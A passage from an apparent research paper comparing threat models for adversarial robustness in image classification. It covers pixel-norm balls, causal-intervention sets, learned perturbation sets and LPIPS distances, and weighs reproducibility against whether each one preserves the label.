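| Limit on the attacker | Is the label kept? | Large changes of style | Certification | What may be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel norm | Only below ε\*(x) | Mostly left out | Yes, for the whole ball | The radius |
| Interventions on M (Zhang, Zhang and Li) | By definition | Included if M covers them | None given | Graph and generator |
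| Counterfactuals (Cai and colleagues) | By definition | Included if the graph covers them | None given | Graph, encoder and decoder |
| Learned set (Wong and Kolter) | If the example pairs keep it | Included if the pairs show them | Yes, for generated images | Generator |
| Unexplained causes (Ehyaei and colleagues) | Assumed | Sensitive attribute only | None given | Causal model |
| Interventions away from the target (Visentin and Cheridito) | The target's rule is kept | Included within the range seen | By theorem | Graph |
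| LPIPS (Laidlaw and colleagues) | Likely at a small radius | Mostly left out | None given | The network that measures distance |

A label that is correct by definition in the causal model may not match the generated image. If the decoder produces an image of an 8 when the label variable is set to 3, the label in the causal model is still 3, and only a person looking at the image would notice the error.

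The pixel ball has practical advantages over all of these threat models. Two laboratories that use the same norm and radius allow the same set of perturbed images, without having to share a generator or distance network. Wong and Kolter acknowledge that a learned set only approximates its target, whereas a set defined by a formula contains everything it should. Mistakes are also easier to catch. When an attack on the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence exceeded the 8/255 limit, Fort could show this by subtracting one image from another. No similar calculation can show that a generated image of a foggy street is realistic or that its label is still correct.

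An exact boundary is of limited use, however, if it encloses the wrong images. Laidlaw and colleagues found that attacks of similar visibility had very different pixel distances but similar LPIPS distances. A pixel ball would need a very large radius to include the warped and recoloured images, and it would then also include many images that people would label differently.

A perfectly aligned distance would amount to a perfect classifier, so every usable threat model will either admit some changes of content or leave out some changes of style. Errors in a learned distance are therefore not enough alone to justify preferring pixel distances. Researchers can make learned threat models more reproducible by publishing a fixed generator or distance network with each benchmark, but they would still have to show people the worst images that result and repeat this check for new models.
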